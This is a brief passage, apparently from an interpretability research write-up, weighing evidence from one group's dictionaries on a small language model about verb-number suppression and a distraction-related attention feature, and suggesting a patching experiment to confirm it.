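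The evidence for the double negative, the greater importance of suppressing singular verbs and the role of 4:attn:429 in distraction all comes from one group's dictionaries for one small model. The distraction result is the most promising, because it explains errors visible in the model's output and could be confirmed by a patching experiment on the original activations.
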